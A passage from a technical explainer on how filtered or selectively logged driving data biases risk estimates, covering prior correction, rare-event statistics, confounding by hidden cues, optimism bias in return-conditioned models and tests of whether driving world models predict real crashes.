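Merging ahead is really 40 times as risky as the alternative, but it looks slightly less risky in the filtered data. The retention rates here are invented, and real filters may remove fewer collisions. The example still shows why one average retention rate for all collisions isn't enough to tell whether a ranking is safe to use.

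### Prior correction

If the retention rates are known, the odds formula can also be reversed to correct the estimate. Multiplying the learned odds for the merge by 19 brings the risk back to 2%. Statisticians have long used this method for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of features such as gap and speed.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, set out the method for political scientists. They describe a dataset with 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. Collecting detailed information on every peaceful pair is expensive, so they recommended keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the rest. A model trained on that sample overestimates the risk of war, and they correct its intercept *β*₀ as follows:

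corrected *β*₀ = estimated *β*₀ − ln[ (1 − *τ*)/*τ* × *ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*) ]

Here *τ* is the share of events in the whole population and *ȳ* is their share in the sample. King and Zeng call this method "prior correction". The expression in square brackets equals *r*₁/*r*₀, so the same formula works when most of the missing records are collisions. For the merge, *τ* is 2% and *ȳ* is 0.107%, so the logarithm is −2.94. Subtracting it raises the intercept by 2.94, which multiplies the odds by 19.

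The other coefficients need no correction. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) likewise found that removing common cases biases only the intercept when the sample is large. King and Zeng extend the result to neural networks whose last step is a logistic function, where only the constant in the output layer needs correcting. Elkan proved an equivalent rule for adjusting the probabilities of any classifier. A video generator has no such constant, so an engineer would have to count the collisions in many generated videos and correct the resulting odds. This correction assumes that the generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

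Engineers can also weight the remaining records differently during training. King and Zeng weight events by *τ*/*ȳ* and other records by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *ȳ*), so each remaining collision counts as 18.6 records and each safe merge as 0.98. King and Zeng prefer prior correction when the researcher is confident that the model has the right form and variables. Otherwise they favour weighting, with corrections for small samples and for the standard errors.

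### What the correction requires

The engineer has to know either the retention rates or the true share of collisions. King and Zeng had lists of all wars and all countries, but driving datasets rarely come with a comparable list.

Shifting the intercept also requires the remaining collisions to be a random sample of all collisions, and the safe endings to be a random sample of all safe endings. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease, because the patients also differ in having sought care and had the right tests. Taking crashes from dashcams and safe driving from a research fleet can cause a similar problem. The two sets can differ in cameras, roads and drivers, and shifting the intercept doesn't remove those differences.

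Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguished types of selection bias by what determines whether a record stays in the sample. If only the outcome does, methods such as Elkan's can correct the bias. If only the features do, logistic regression is still right in large samples, as long as every kind of case has some chance of staying. Zadrozny held that if both do, the relation between features and outcome can't be learned from the selected sample unless someone has also recorded the variables that control selection for every case, including the missing ones.

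The bias is easier to correct when engineers know how the sampling rate depends on the situation. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) covers samples in which the rate of keeping common cases varies with their features, and corrects the log odds by a different amount for each case. In the tunnel example, an engineer would multiply the odds by 19 inside the tunnel and by 1.9 after it.

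The engineer could instead keep the learned risks and change the merging threshold. The correct threshold of 0.5% would become 0.026% in the tunnel and 0.26% after it. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) notes that, in logistic regression, separate intercepts for each group are equivalent to separate thresholds.

Severity needs a different treatment, because nobody knows how hard an impact will be before it happens. King and Zeng's derivation covers models with several outcomes, so an engineer could treat minor and severe collisions as separate outcomes, each with its own correction. This requires knowing the share of each and having a random sample of both.

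### Too few collisions to correct well

Even an exact correction doesn't restore the information in the deleted records. The full set of merges had 200 collisions, enough to estimate the risk to within about 7%. The filtered set has only 10, so the uncertainty rises to about 32%, which makes the corrected estimate 2% give or take 0.6 percentage points. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) argued that the number of events matters more than their rarity. By his rule of thumb, a 2% event rate is a problem with 20 events in 1,000 cases but may be fine with 200 in 10,000.

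King and Zeng also found that logistic regression tends to underestimate rare events even when nobody has removed any. With few events, the model has a poor picture of the less typical ones, and it draws the line between events and non-events too far towards the events. For a simple model with one feature, they give a rough approximation of the resulting bias in the intercept:

(*π̄* − 0.5) / (*n π̄* (1 − *π̄*))

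Here *n* is the number of cases and *π̄* is the average probability of an event. With all 10,000 merges, the bias is about −0.002, which hardly matters. With the 10 remaining collisions, it is about −0.05, which lowers the estimated odds by 5%. If only one collision remained, the bias would be about −0.5, which would lower the estimated odds by roughly 40%.

Rarity alone can lower a risk estimate, but in the merge example its effect is tiny compared with the filter's factor of 19. The two effects need separate corrections. King and Zeng provide a correction for small samples, but *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* reports that it overcorrects somewhat with fewer than about 200 cases, and recommends penalised logistic regression instead.

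### When no collisions remain

If *r*₁ is zero, the learned odds are zero whatever the true odds were, so we can't work out the true risk from the remaining data. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 swerves past a van ended in a collision, and the remaining swerves had a 100% success rate. They would have had the same rate if 30 or 900 had ended in a collision.

Reweighting doesn't help, because there are no collisions to weight. King and Zeng's weight for events, *τ*/*ȳ*, would divide by zero. More generally, the reweighting method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) requires every outcome that can occur in use to also occur in the training data.

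Knowing the true share of collisions helps only a little. An engineer who learns from an outside source that 2% of merges end in a collision can report that average. But the dataset still has no collisions to compare with the other merges, so the planner can't learn from it which merges to avoid.

If a company logged the start of every merge, it could work from a count of missing records, as Wald did. Suppose 1,000 merges into short gaps began, 931 records of safe merges remain, and the company knows that it keeps 95% of the records of safe merges. Then 980 merges ended safely, and the other 20 ended in collisions.

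However, this subtraction is sensitive to small errors in *r*₀. If the company actually keeps 94% of safe endings, there were about 990 of them and only 10 collisions, so an error of one percentage point has doubled the estimated risk.

### What zero collisions can establish

Unfiltered data with no collisions can still place an upper bound on the risk. If each of *n* independent cases has the same probability *p* of a collision, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 merges without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is therefore about 0.1% per merge.

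*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. The rule means that a risk above 0.1% would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that 0.1% is the best estimate of the risk.

The same reasoning applies to road tests. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), demonstrating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence takes 275 million failure-free miles. Dividing 3 by that death rate gives the same distance.

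O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. Three thousand clips of the same few drivers at one junction are not 3,000 independent cases. The bound also applies only to actions that appear in the data.

In a filtered sample, the rule limits only the learned risk. Suppose 3,000 merges remain after the filter that keeps 5% of collisions and 95% of safe endings, and none of them ended in a collision. The learned risk is at most 0.1%, but the bound on the true odds is 19 times higher, which allows a true risk of up to about 1.9%. If the filter removes every collision, all the remaining merges will be safe whatever the true risk is, so even three million of them would put no limit on it.

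### Averages of the worst outcomes

Some planners use conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst few per cent of outcomes, alongside the ordinary mean to avoid actions that are usually fine but occasionally disastrous. This measure can be especially sensitive to a filter that removes the most severe cases.

Suppose that of 1,000 merges, 950 cause a delay with a loss of 5 units each, 40 end in a scrape with a loss of 100 each, and 10 end in a serious crash with a loss of 1,000 each. The filter removes only the 10 serious crashes.

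| Measure | All 1,000 merges | 990 remaining merges | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 18.75 | 8.84 | 53% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

Removing the serious crashes lowers the mean by only about half, because delays and scrapes still contribute to it. The average of the worst 1% falls much further, because it was calculated entirely from serious crashes and is now calculated from scrapes. A planner that uses this average to be cautious would lose most of its protection, even though 99% of the records remain.

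The tail average doesn't always fall by a larger percentage than the mean. In the first merge example, collisions are the only cost and the filter keeps 5% of them. The mean falls by 95%, from 20 to 1.07, and the average of the worst 1% falls by 89%, from 1,000 to about 107. The tail average falls most relative to the mean when the filter mainly removes the most severe cases and the mean includes many ordinary costs that the filter keeps.

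## Why data from safe drivers mislead about other actions

Even a complete log can give a badly wrong risk estimate, because drivers take risks mainly when they can see that the risk will work out. Suppose a driver has 1,000 chances to merge in front of another car in dense traffic. The other driver would yield in 600 of them and keep going in 400. The merging driver can usually tell which from a glance, a wave or a slight hesitation, but the log doesn't record these cues. She merges in 90% of the cases where the other driver would yield and in 5% of the rest.

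| | Other driver would yield | Other driver would keep going | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She merges | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| She waits | 60 | 380 | 440 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Other drivers yielded in 540 of her 560 logged merges, or 96.4%. A planner that merges regardless meets a yielding driver only 60% of the time. If it uses the log's rate, it will predict that 3.6% of drivers keep going, when the real share is 40%, about eleven times as high. Not every encounter with a driver who keeps going would end in a collision, since either car might still brake.

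Her choices shift the odds just as removing records by outcome does. The true odds of yielding are 1.5 to 1, and she is 18 times as likely to merge when the other driver would yield, so the odds among her merges are 27 to 1. But here an engineer can't reverse the calculation, because the log doesn't contain her merge rates of 90% and 5%. It includes all 440 waits, but not what the other driver would have done if she had merged. From the log alone, the overall share of drivers who would yield could be anywhere from 54%, if none of those 440 would have yielded, to 98%, if all of them would have.

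A planner that imitates her has a similar problem. Without the cues, it can at best copy how often she merges. It would merge in 560 of 1,000 encounters regardless of what the other driver intends, and about 224 of those drivers would keep going, compared with 20 when she merged.

The bias comes from cues that the driver saw but the planner doesn't receive. If the cameras recorded the other car's hesitation and the model could use it, the model could learn separate yielding rates for cars that hesitate and cars that don't. Better sensors can therefore reduce the problem, although it may be hard to tell whether any cue is still missing.

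### Three predictions about one merge

The example gives three different probabilities that the other driver yields, depending on what someone wants to know.

A conditional prediction describes what usually accompanies an action in the data. The other driver yields in 96.4% of recorded merges, so P(yield | merge) = 0.964 in this data.

The effect of an intervention is what happens when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of the circumstances. If an engineer programs the car to merge every time, the other driver yields 60% of the time. This probability is written as P(yield | do(merge)), where "do" means that the merge no longer carries any information about the other driver.

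A counterfactual concerns one past encounter. Suppose she waited, and someone later asks whether the other driver would have yielded if she had merged. Of the 440 drivers she waited for, 60 would have yielded, so the probability is 13.6%. This is far below 60% because her decision to wait is evidence that the other driver looked unwilling to yield. Footage of the other car speeding up would lower the probability further.

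In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) take these distinctions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged them as the rungs of a "ladder of causation". Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. The first, abduction, uses everything observed, including the outcome, to infer what the situation was. The second replaces the action, and the third predicts what would have followed in that same situation.

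A planner choosing an action needs to predict what that action would cause. According to Zhang and colleagues, a prediction conditioned on a recorded action matches that effect only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the model gets from the preceding history. That would be true if a driver had decided each merge by tossing a coin. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) also argue that current world models don't show how the world would respond to an action nobody took just because they accept actions as input. They want claims about such responses to come with explicit causal assumptions and, where possible, support from interactive simulation or experiments.

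### Overconfident predictions that others will yield

Some researchers build predictors that take the ego vehicle's plan as an input, because a planner that ignores its influence on others tends to be too cautious. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) expressed the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) objected in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a model trained on logs instead learns what other drivers did when the ego vehicle happened to follow path X.

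Tang and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. A human drives one at 8 metres per second, and the other is a robot car travelling at 5 metres per second, so the human would normally go first. The robot car plans to accelerate hard, to 10 metres per second, and force its way through. In the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When they simulated the robot car carrying out the plan, the human didn't always yield, and when the human did, the braking began much later than predicted.

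The conditional prediction comes from traffic in which both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and give way when the other has priority. In that traffic, a slower car usually accelerates through the crossing only after the faster one has begun to slow down. The end of the accelerating car's path is therefore evidence that the human slowed down at the start of theirs, and the prediction relies on that evidence. Tang and colleagues compare this to a human driver who knows the robot car's plan in advance. A real driver can react only to what the robot car has done so far.

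Tang and colleagues looked for the same flaw in a real model, the trajectory predictor Trajectron++, using the public driving dataset nuScenes. They split the ego vehicle's next six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of another road user's first two seconds. They used the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a result among several inputs. The later two parts should get no credit, because nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened yet. These parts still received about 39% of the credit for lower average position error, though the values varied widely between cases. Their credit fell to almost zero once the team blocked the connection that carried later ego positions into earlier predictions.

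The flaw can raise a model's ordinary accuracy scores. On one likelihood score, the original model improved on a version without the ego plan by 13.4%, and the corrected model by only 4.8%. A test on logged data always supplies the path the ego vehicle actually took, so a model can gain accuracy by using that path as a clue to what other road users had already begun to do. This advantage disappears when the path comes from a planner instead.

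Tang and colleagues did not measure how many accidents this would cause. They expected the effect to appear only in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic. Their correction wouldn't fix the merge example, because the hidden cue influences the driver's decision from the start. Even the first half-second of her merge gives evidence about the other driver that the planner's own merge would not.

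Later predictors have dealt with part of the problem. Tang and colleagues had suggested modelling all the vehicles together and then overriding the ego vehicle's actions. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) takes a similar approach, running a learned driving policy for every vehicle in a closed-loop simulation, then replacing one vehicle's accelerations with constant braking for five seconds while the others respond step by step. Predicted vehicles can also react too little. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that its model predicted another vehicle would yield when the ego vehicle planned to pass, but that in some cases the other vehicles didn't react to a change of plan, which led to predicted collisions. A more recent model, in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory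 Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and Song, 2026), generates a set of predictions for surrounding road users from the ego vehicle's possible motions.

### Optimism bias in return-conditioned models

A model can make a similar mistake with data from drivers who have no special knowledge, if it chooses actions by working back from good results. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied two such methods in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. Both learn from sequences of situations, actions and rewards. An action's return is the total reward that follows it. Decision Transformer takes a target return as input and outputs the action most likely to lead to it, judging by the data. Trajectory Transformer generates many possible continuations, each with its own actions and results, and keeps those with the highest predicted return.

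Villaflor and colleagues showed the problem with a decision that has only five states, a starting state and four possible endings:

| Action | Possible returns, equally likely | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 or −10 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 or +4 | 5 |

The data come from someone who chooses at random, so they cover both actions and contain no hidden cues. Action 2 is better on average and in the worst case. However, a common rule for Decision Transformer sets the target to the highest return in the data, which is 10. Only action 1 produced a 10, so the model always picks action 1. Trajectory Transformer also picks it, because the best continuation it can generate is the one in which action 1 returns 10.

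Asking for a return of 10 limits the model to the records in which action 1 was lucky and leaves out the equally common ones in which the same action lost 10. The model then treats the luck as a result of the action. In the merge example, the highest returns would come from merges in which the other driver yielded, so a model with a high target would merge as if the other driver would always yield.

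Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that more data don't help. In their example, a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If both are equally common in the data, a third of the records with a return of 1 are gambles. A model that learns from those records gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17, although the safe action would return 1 every time. Paster and colleagues proved that such a model can reliably reach a target only if the environment behaves the same way in the records selected by that target as it does overall. Their method groups records so that group membership doesn't depend on luck, then uses each group's average return as the target.

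### Optimism bias on simulated roads

A driver's luck in traffic often depends on what other drivers do. Villaflor and colleagues first tested a simple case in which the ego vehicle follows another car. Half the time the lead car speeds away, and half the time it brakes hard at the last possible moment, but nothing beforehand shows which it will do. The training data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness and included some collisions. The researchers then used two benchmarks in CARLA, a driving simulator. NoCrash tests driving in dense town traffic, and a modified version of Leaderboard adds harder manoeuvres such as lane changes.

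| Method | Car following, success | NoCrash, success | Leaderboard, collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 100% | 95.3% | 4.6 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 50% | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 100% | 96.0% | 1.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 100% | 89.0% | 3.2 |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 100% | 96.3% | 1.9 |

The paper's method trains one model of the ego vehicle's behaviour and another of how the world responds. It generates up to 256 combinations of plan and response, then chooses the plan whose worst predicted future is best.

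In the car-following test, Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked when given the highest target return, and a lower target prevented the crashes. Trajectory Transformer was safe with its default search but crashed in about 8% of trials with a more aggressive one. Decision Transformer's NoCrash result is less clear, because the standard deviation of its success rate across three training runs was 7.1 percentage points, larger than the gap between its success rate and that of imitation learning.

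On Leaderboard, the highest target caused no visible harm. Decision Transformer collided about as rarely as the method designed to avoid optimism, and much less often than imitation learning. This may be because the Leaderboard data came from a single autopilot, whereas the other two datasets included aggressive drivers. If no driver in the data takes risks, the highest returns need not come from risky driving that happened to succeed. Villaflor and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the mixed results suggest that the size of the bias depends heavily on the data and the task.

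Tuning the target doesn't easily solve the problem. Villaflor and colleagues found the best value "quite arbitrary" and expected it to be hard to choose for a new place without driving there first.

### Matched replays in CARLA

Developers also use world models to estimate what would have happened in a recorded encounter if the ego vehicle had acted differently. They usually give the model the recorded history and a new action, then treat the generated video as the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a direct prediction and point out that it ignores whatever the cameras recorded after that history ended. For example, if the cameras then recorded a red car emerging from a side street, a direct prediction doesn't use that information.

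A real road shows the result of only one action per encounter, so Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, where they could replay the same scene. For each of 186 cases they made three recordings with the same first 1.5 seconds:

1. **The original recording.** The ego vehicle follows its original path, and an event occurs. A car pulls out of a side street, for instance, or the car ahead brakes.
2. **The correct answer.** The ego vehicle accelerates, brakes or stops instead, and the same event occurs.
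3. **The event-free version.** The ego vehicle makes the same change as in the second recording, but the event doesn't occur.

The recovered fraction is a score that compares one second of generated video with the second and third recordings, using a neural network's summary of each image. It is 1 if the video matches the correct answer, 0 if it matches the event-free version, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both.

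The two models were Vista, which generates video by gradually removing noise, and DrivingWorld, which generates it one piece at a time. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each model the missing evidence. They estimated the distance of every pixel in the original footage, moved the pixels to where they would appear from the ego vehicle's new position, and let the model fill in the rest.

| Event | Vista, direct → with evidence | DrivingWorld, direct → with evidence |
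|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 → 0.75 | 0.25 → 0.74 |
| Car cuts in | 0.45 → 0.73 | 0.39 → 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.37 → 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 → 0.70 | 0.31 → 0.67 |

Direct predictions can therefore omit an event that occurred. In one side-street example, neither model showed the car. In a cut-in example, Vista removed the other car and DrivingWorld left it in its original lane.

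Nearly all the improvement came from the moved footage. The scores were already 0.68 and 0.67 before the models filled in anything, so the experiment shows the value of the missing evidence more than any skill the models have at using it. The recovered fraction is also a fairly lenient measure, since footage from a different case with a similar event still scored 0.62 and 0.64, although a separate measure of visual difference showed that the scene was wrong.

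The low scores reflect a failure to use evidence, but do not by themselves show a bias towards safety. The history is nearly the same whether or not the event follows, so no model could tell which version is correct from the history and the new action alone. Suppose cars waiting in such side streets pull out 5% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model would show the car pulling out in 5% of its videos and score about 0.05, lower than either model in the table. All the events in the benchmark are also potential hazards, so a tendency to omit hazards would produce the same scores as a tendency to omit anything the history doesn't reveal.

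The other vehicles follow fixed scripts and never react to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues defend this for a one-second window because drivers need about that long to respond, but the assumption would be wrong over longer periods. They also tested both models on a kind of simulated imagery that neither was trained on, which may account for some of the errors. The method needs footage of what happened next, so it suits investigating past incidents but not deciding whether to merge, when no such footage exists yet.

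### How wrong predictions change the ego plan

A wrong prediction about another driver matters only if it affects what the ego vehicle does. This is easy to check in a system that makes explicit predictions and then plans around them, but many learned planners go from inputs to an action without a separate prediction step. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside three driving models: one they trained by imitation, one they trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator), and SMART, which predicts the paths of several vehicles together.

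Jeon and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that decode a model's internal activations. One probe decoded where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, and a second decoded where the ego vehicle would be. They then changed the activations for the other vehicle, for example to put it on the ego vehicle's path, and checked whether the decoded ego plan changed too.

| Model | Ego plan changed, all cases | Ego plan improved after correcting a wrong prediction |
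|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 36 of 59 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37 of 58 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 40 of 64 | 7 of 13 |

This is good evidence that predictions about other vehicles can change the ego plan, because Jeon and colleagues altered the predictions directly instead of looking for a correlation. But the plan stayed the same in more than a third of cases, and correcting a wrong prediction helped in only 20 of 34. The samples are small, and no vehicle drove the decoded plans. The decoding is also coarse, with grid cells 12.5 metres wide.

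The same probes showed that in simulated collisions, the imitation model's predictive signal for the nearby vehicle became clearly concentrated only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement learning model showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to examine.

When Jeon and colleagues also removed all the other vehicles from recorded scenes, which should make driving easier, both the imitation and the reinforcement learning models left the road more often. The researchers suspect that the models had come to depend on other vehicles because the training recordings nearly always contain several. Training on more scenes reduced the effect.

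### Choosing the best of many actions

A planner that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk from many candidates will favour actions whose risk the model has most underestimated. This happens even if the model's errors average out to zero.

Suppose one action has a true risk of 0.5%, which the model estimates correctly, and every other action has a true risk of 5%. The model gets 98% of these other actions right, rates 1% of them at 0.1%, and rates another 1% at 9.9%. The errors average to zero, but only the underestimates affect the planner's choice, because it would have rejected the overestimated actions anyway.

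With one risky alternative, the planner chooses it 1% of the time. With ten, the chance that the model has underestimated the risk of at least one is about 10%, and with 99 it is 63%. With 99 alternatives, the actions the planner chooses have an average estimated risk of 0.25% but an average true risk of 3.3%. The vehicle is more dangerous because the planner considers more options, even though the model is just as accurate as before.

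The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but similar paths usually share errors, so a planner that scores a library of 16,384 paths has fewer than 16,384 separate chances to go wrong. Missing actions add another problem because a model can underestimate a whole group of actions that recorded drivers avoided. Tang and colleagues warned that a planner could exploit a predictor's errors on unfamiliar plans, and recommended a detector to identify such plans. Another option is to keep the planner close to recorded actions.

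Scoring an action by its best possible future adds a further bias. In the merge example, suppose the planner has an accurate model, generates five futures for each check, and scores the merge by the best one. In 99% of checks, at least one future will include a driver who yields, even though 40% of drivers keep going. Trajectory Transformer's search is prone to this error. Averaging over the futures would avoid it. Scoring the merge by its worst future would too, but 92% of checks would then include a driver who keeps going, so the planner would hardly ever merge.

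Neither approach helps if the futures come from a model that learned the 96.4% yielding rate from the recorded merges. The average would be wrong, and the worst of five futures would have only a 17% chance of showing a driver who keeps going.

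## Testing driving world models on the moments before real crashes

To find out whether a world model underestimates danger, researchers can start it just before a real crash and check whether the video it generates contains a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports such a test on 100 dashcam scenes from MM-AU, a public collection of accident videos. The vehicle carrying the camera crashes in every scene.

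The researchers started predictions at four points, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the crash. Each time, the model got one camera frame and the ego vehicle's recorded path, but nothing about how other road users would move. It generated one 25-frame video, which a person labelled "collision" or "no collision". The researchers tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, and their own "neutral world model", which they trained on both ordinary driving and crash videos.

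Starting the prediction half a second before the crash is the most informative test because the crash is by then almost unavoidable. Two cars closing at 10 metres per second are 5 metres apart at that point, and even instant hard braking would shorten the distance covered by only about a metre. Two seconds before the crash, the other driver might still prevent it, so even a good model should sometimes predict a safe ending.

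### Recall and false collisions

| Model | Collision recall at 0.5 s (95% interval) | False collisions, 50 safe MM-AU clips | False collisions, 100 nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% (5–16%) | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% (7–20%) | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% (78–91%) | 8% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM had low recall from all four starting points. Their recall rose as the starting point moved closer to the crash, so the table shows their best figures.

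The safe MM-AU clips are a check on whether the neutral model has simply learned to predict a crash in any footage that looks like MM-AU. The model predicted a collision in 4 of the 50 clips, compared with 1 each for Vista and GEM. With so few clips, chance could explain the difference, and the neutral model's true rate could be from about 3% to 19%.

Recall and the false collision rate together determine how much a generated video should change a risk estimate. By Bayes' rule, a video with a safe ending multiplies the odds of a collision by

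(1 − recall) / (1 − false collision rate)

On the MM-AU clips, this ratio is 0.91/0.98 = 0.93 for Vista and 0.14/0.92 = 0.15 for the neutral model. If other evidence puts the risk of a crash at 10%, a safe video from Vista lowers it only to 9.4%, while one from the neutral model lowers it to 1.7%. Vista's safe endings are therefore almost useless for ruling out a crash, at least when distinguishing a crash half a second away from ordinary driving.

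### How the crash disappeared

For the half-second start, the researchers sorted the videos without a collision into four groups:

- The ego vehicle leaves the path it was given, for example by stopping early.
- The ego vehicle and the other road user move at similar speeds, so the gap never closes, or the video freezes or degrades.
- The other road user changes speed or direction.
- The other road user fades out of view.

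The most common outcome for both Vista and GEM was that the ego vehicle left its path. Together with similar speeds and frozen or degraded videos, this accounted for nearly two-thirds of all 100 scenes. In roughly another quarter, the other road user moved differently or disappeared. In one real crash, a van crossed in front of the ego vehicle and they collided. The van vanished in Vista's video, and the ego vehicle stopped in GEM's. In a rear-end crash, the car in front kept pace with the ego vehicle in Vista's video and accelerated away in GEM's.

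These examples suggest that the models predicted the approach incorrectly and also had trouble drawing the impact. A model that could predict the approach but not draw the impact would still bring the vehicles together, then perhaps blur or merge them. This is hard to judge overall because the second group combines smooth videos in which the gap stays constant with videos that break down.

The groups also aren't enough to show that the models' errors lean towards safety. If a model made the ego vehicle go too fast, the video would probably still end in a collision and count as a success. Only errors that happen to prevent the crash appear among the failures. Checking this would require measuring errors in speed and position in all the videos, including those with collisions.

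### Why video-quality scores miss wrong outcomes

Researchers usually evaluate generated video with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). Both use a neural network to turn images or video into lists of numbers, called features, and then compare a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones:

*D* = |*μ*ᵣ − *μ*₉|² + tr[*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*₉ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ^½ *Σ*₉ *Σ*ᵣ^½)^½]

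Here *μ*ᵣ and *μ*₉ are the average features of the real and generated collections, and *Σ*ᵣ and *Σ*₉ describe how the features vary together. A lower distance is better. FID uses features of single frames, and FVD uses features of whole clips.

Neither score measures whether a video has the right ending for its starting frame. Suppose a model outputs the 100 real videos but assigns each one to the wrong scene. The two collections are identical, so both distances are zero, the best possible score. FID wouldn't change even if every video played backwards, and the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that such frame-level scores don't measure consistency between frames. FVD uses motion, but *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025) says it tends to weight frame quality over realistic movement.

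The neutral model's FID and FVD on ordinary driving were similar to or better than those of Vista and GEM, so these scores barely reflect the large difference in collision recall. The scores for the MM-AU clips are also rough estimates, because FVD requires estimating about 80,000 variances and covariances for its 400 features, and the researchers had only 50 videos.

Even when a world model generates a crash, the physics may be wrong. In *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure whether generated vehicles conserve momentum when they collide. If a car hits a stationary car of the same mass and both stop on contact, the momentum error is 100%. Chen and colleagues found that videos with high visual quality often contained severe physical errors. The benchmark covers collisions that a model has been asked to produce, so it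 doesn't show whether the model would predict a collision without being asked for one.

### What a single frame reveals

Vista's and GEM's probabilities could be right despite their low recall, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the other vehicles are moving. A car 5 metres ahead may look much the same in a slow queue as half a second before a rear-end crash. The ego path gives the ego vehicle's speed, but the model has to estimate the other car's.

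If only 2% of the moments that look like a particular frame end in a crash, a perfectly calibrated model would have a recall of about 2% on those crashes. Zhang and colleagues' CARLA benchmark has the same limitation.

This argument is weaker for scenes where a collision is likely at almost any plausible speed, such as when a van is sideways across the lane 5 metres ahead and the given path runs straight through it. Separate results for side and rear-end collisions, or a test that gave the models one second of earlier video, would help show how much of the low recall comes from missing information.

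The neutral model may have learned to predict a collision whenever another vehicle is close, because about 41% of its training samples were crash clips, far above the share on real roads. The false collision rates can't rule this out if the safe clips are mostly calm driving. A stricter test would use near misses that look like the crash scenes half a second before the vehicles come closest. If the neutral model predicted a collision in most of those too, its high recall would be much less impressive.

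### The path given to the models

The ego path given to the models may also reveal part of the outcome. It consists of four positions, from frames 5, 10, 15 and 20 after the prediction starts. The frames appear to be a sixth of a second apart, which puts the positions at about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds. When a prediction starts half a second before the crash, all four positions are from after the impact.

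Suppose the ego vehicle hits a car 5 metres ahead and comes to rest almost immediately. The four positions would all lie about 5 metres from the start. A model trained on safe driving might treat this path as an instruction to brake and stop just short of the car. The neutral model, trained on thousands of crash clips with similar paths, could learn that such an abrupt stop usually follows an impact. This would increase the difference in recall even if the neutral model were no better at judging danger from the scene. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of leak in trajectory predictors.

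MM-AU has no recorded vehicle positions, so the researchers estimated the paths from the dashcam video and smoothed them over neighbouring frames. Smoothing can spread a sudden stop into the moments before the impact, making the stop look even more like braking. The size of these effects is unknown, but someone could easily test them by replacing the path after the impact with a continuation at the earlier speed and running all three models again.

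The ego vehicle may also leave its commanded path because the model follows commands poorly. Developers can measure this separately from outcomes. ACT-Bench, for instance, estimates the ego path from the generated video and compares it with the commanded one (*VehDyn*, 2026). A model that strays just as far in harmless scenes has a general control problem, but if it strays mainly when the commanded path leads into another vehicle, the problem is closer to survivorship bias.

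However, poor control can't easily explain the whole gap. Suppose we exclude every scene in the first two groups, nearly two-thirds of the total, as a control failure. Vista would then have predicted collisions in 9 of about 35 remaining scenes (26%) and GEM in 12 of about 35 (34%), both still far below 86%.

### How reliable the labels are

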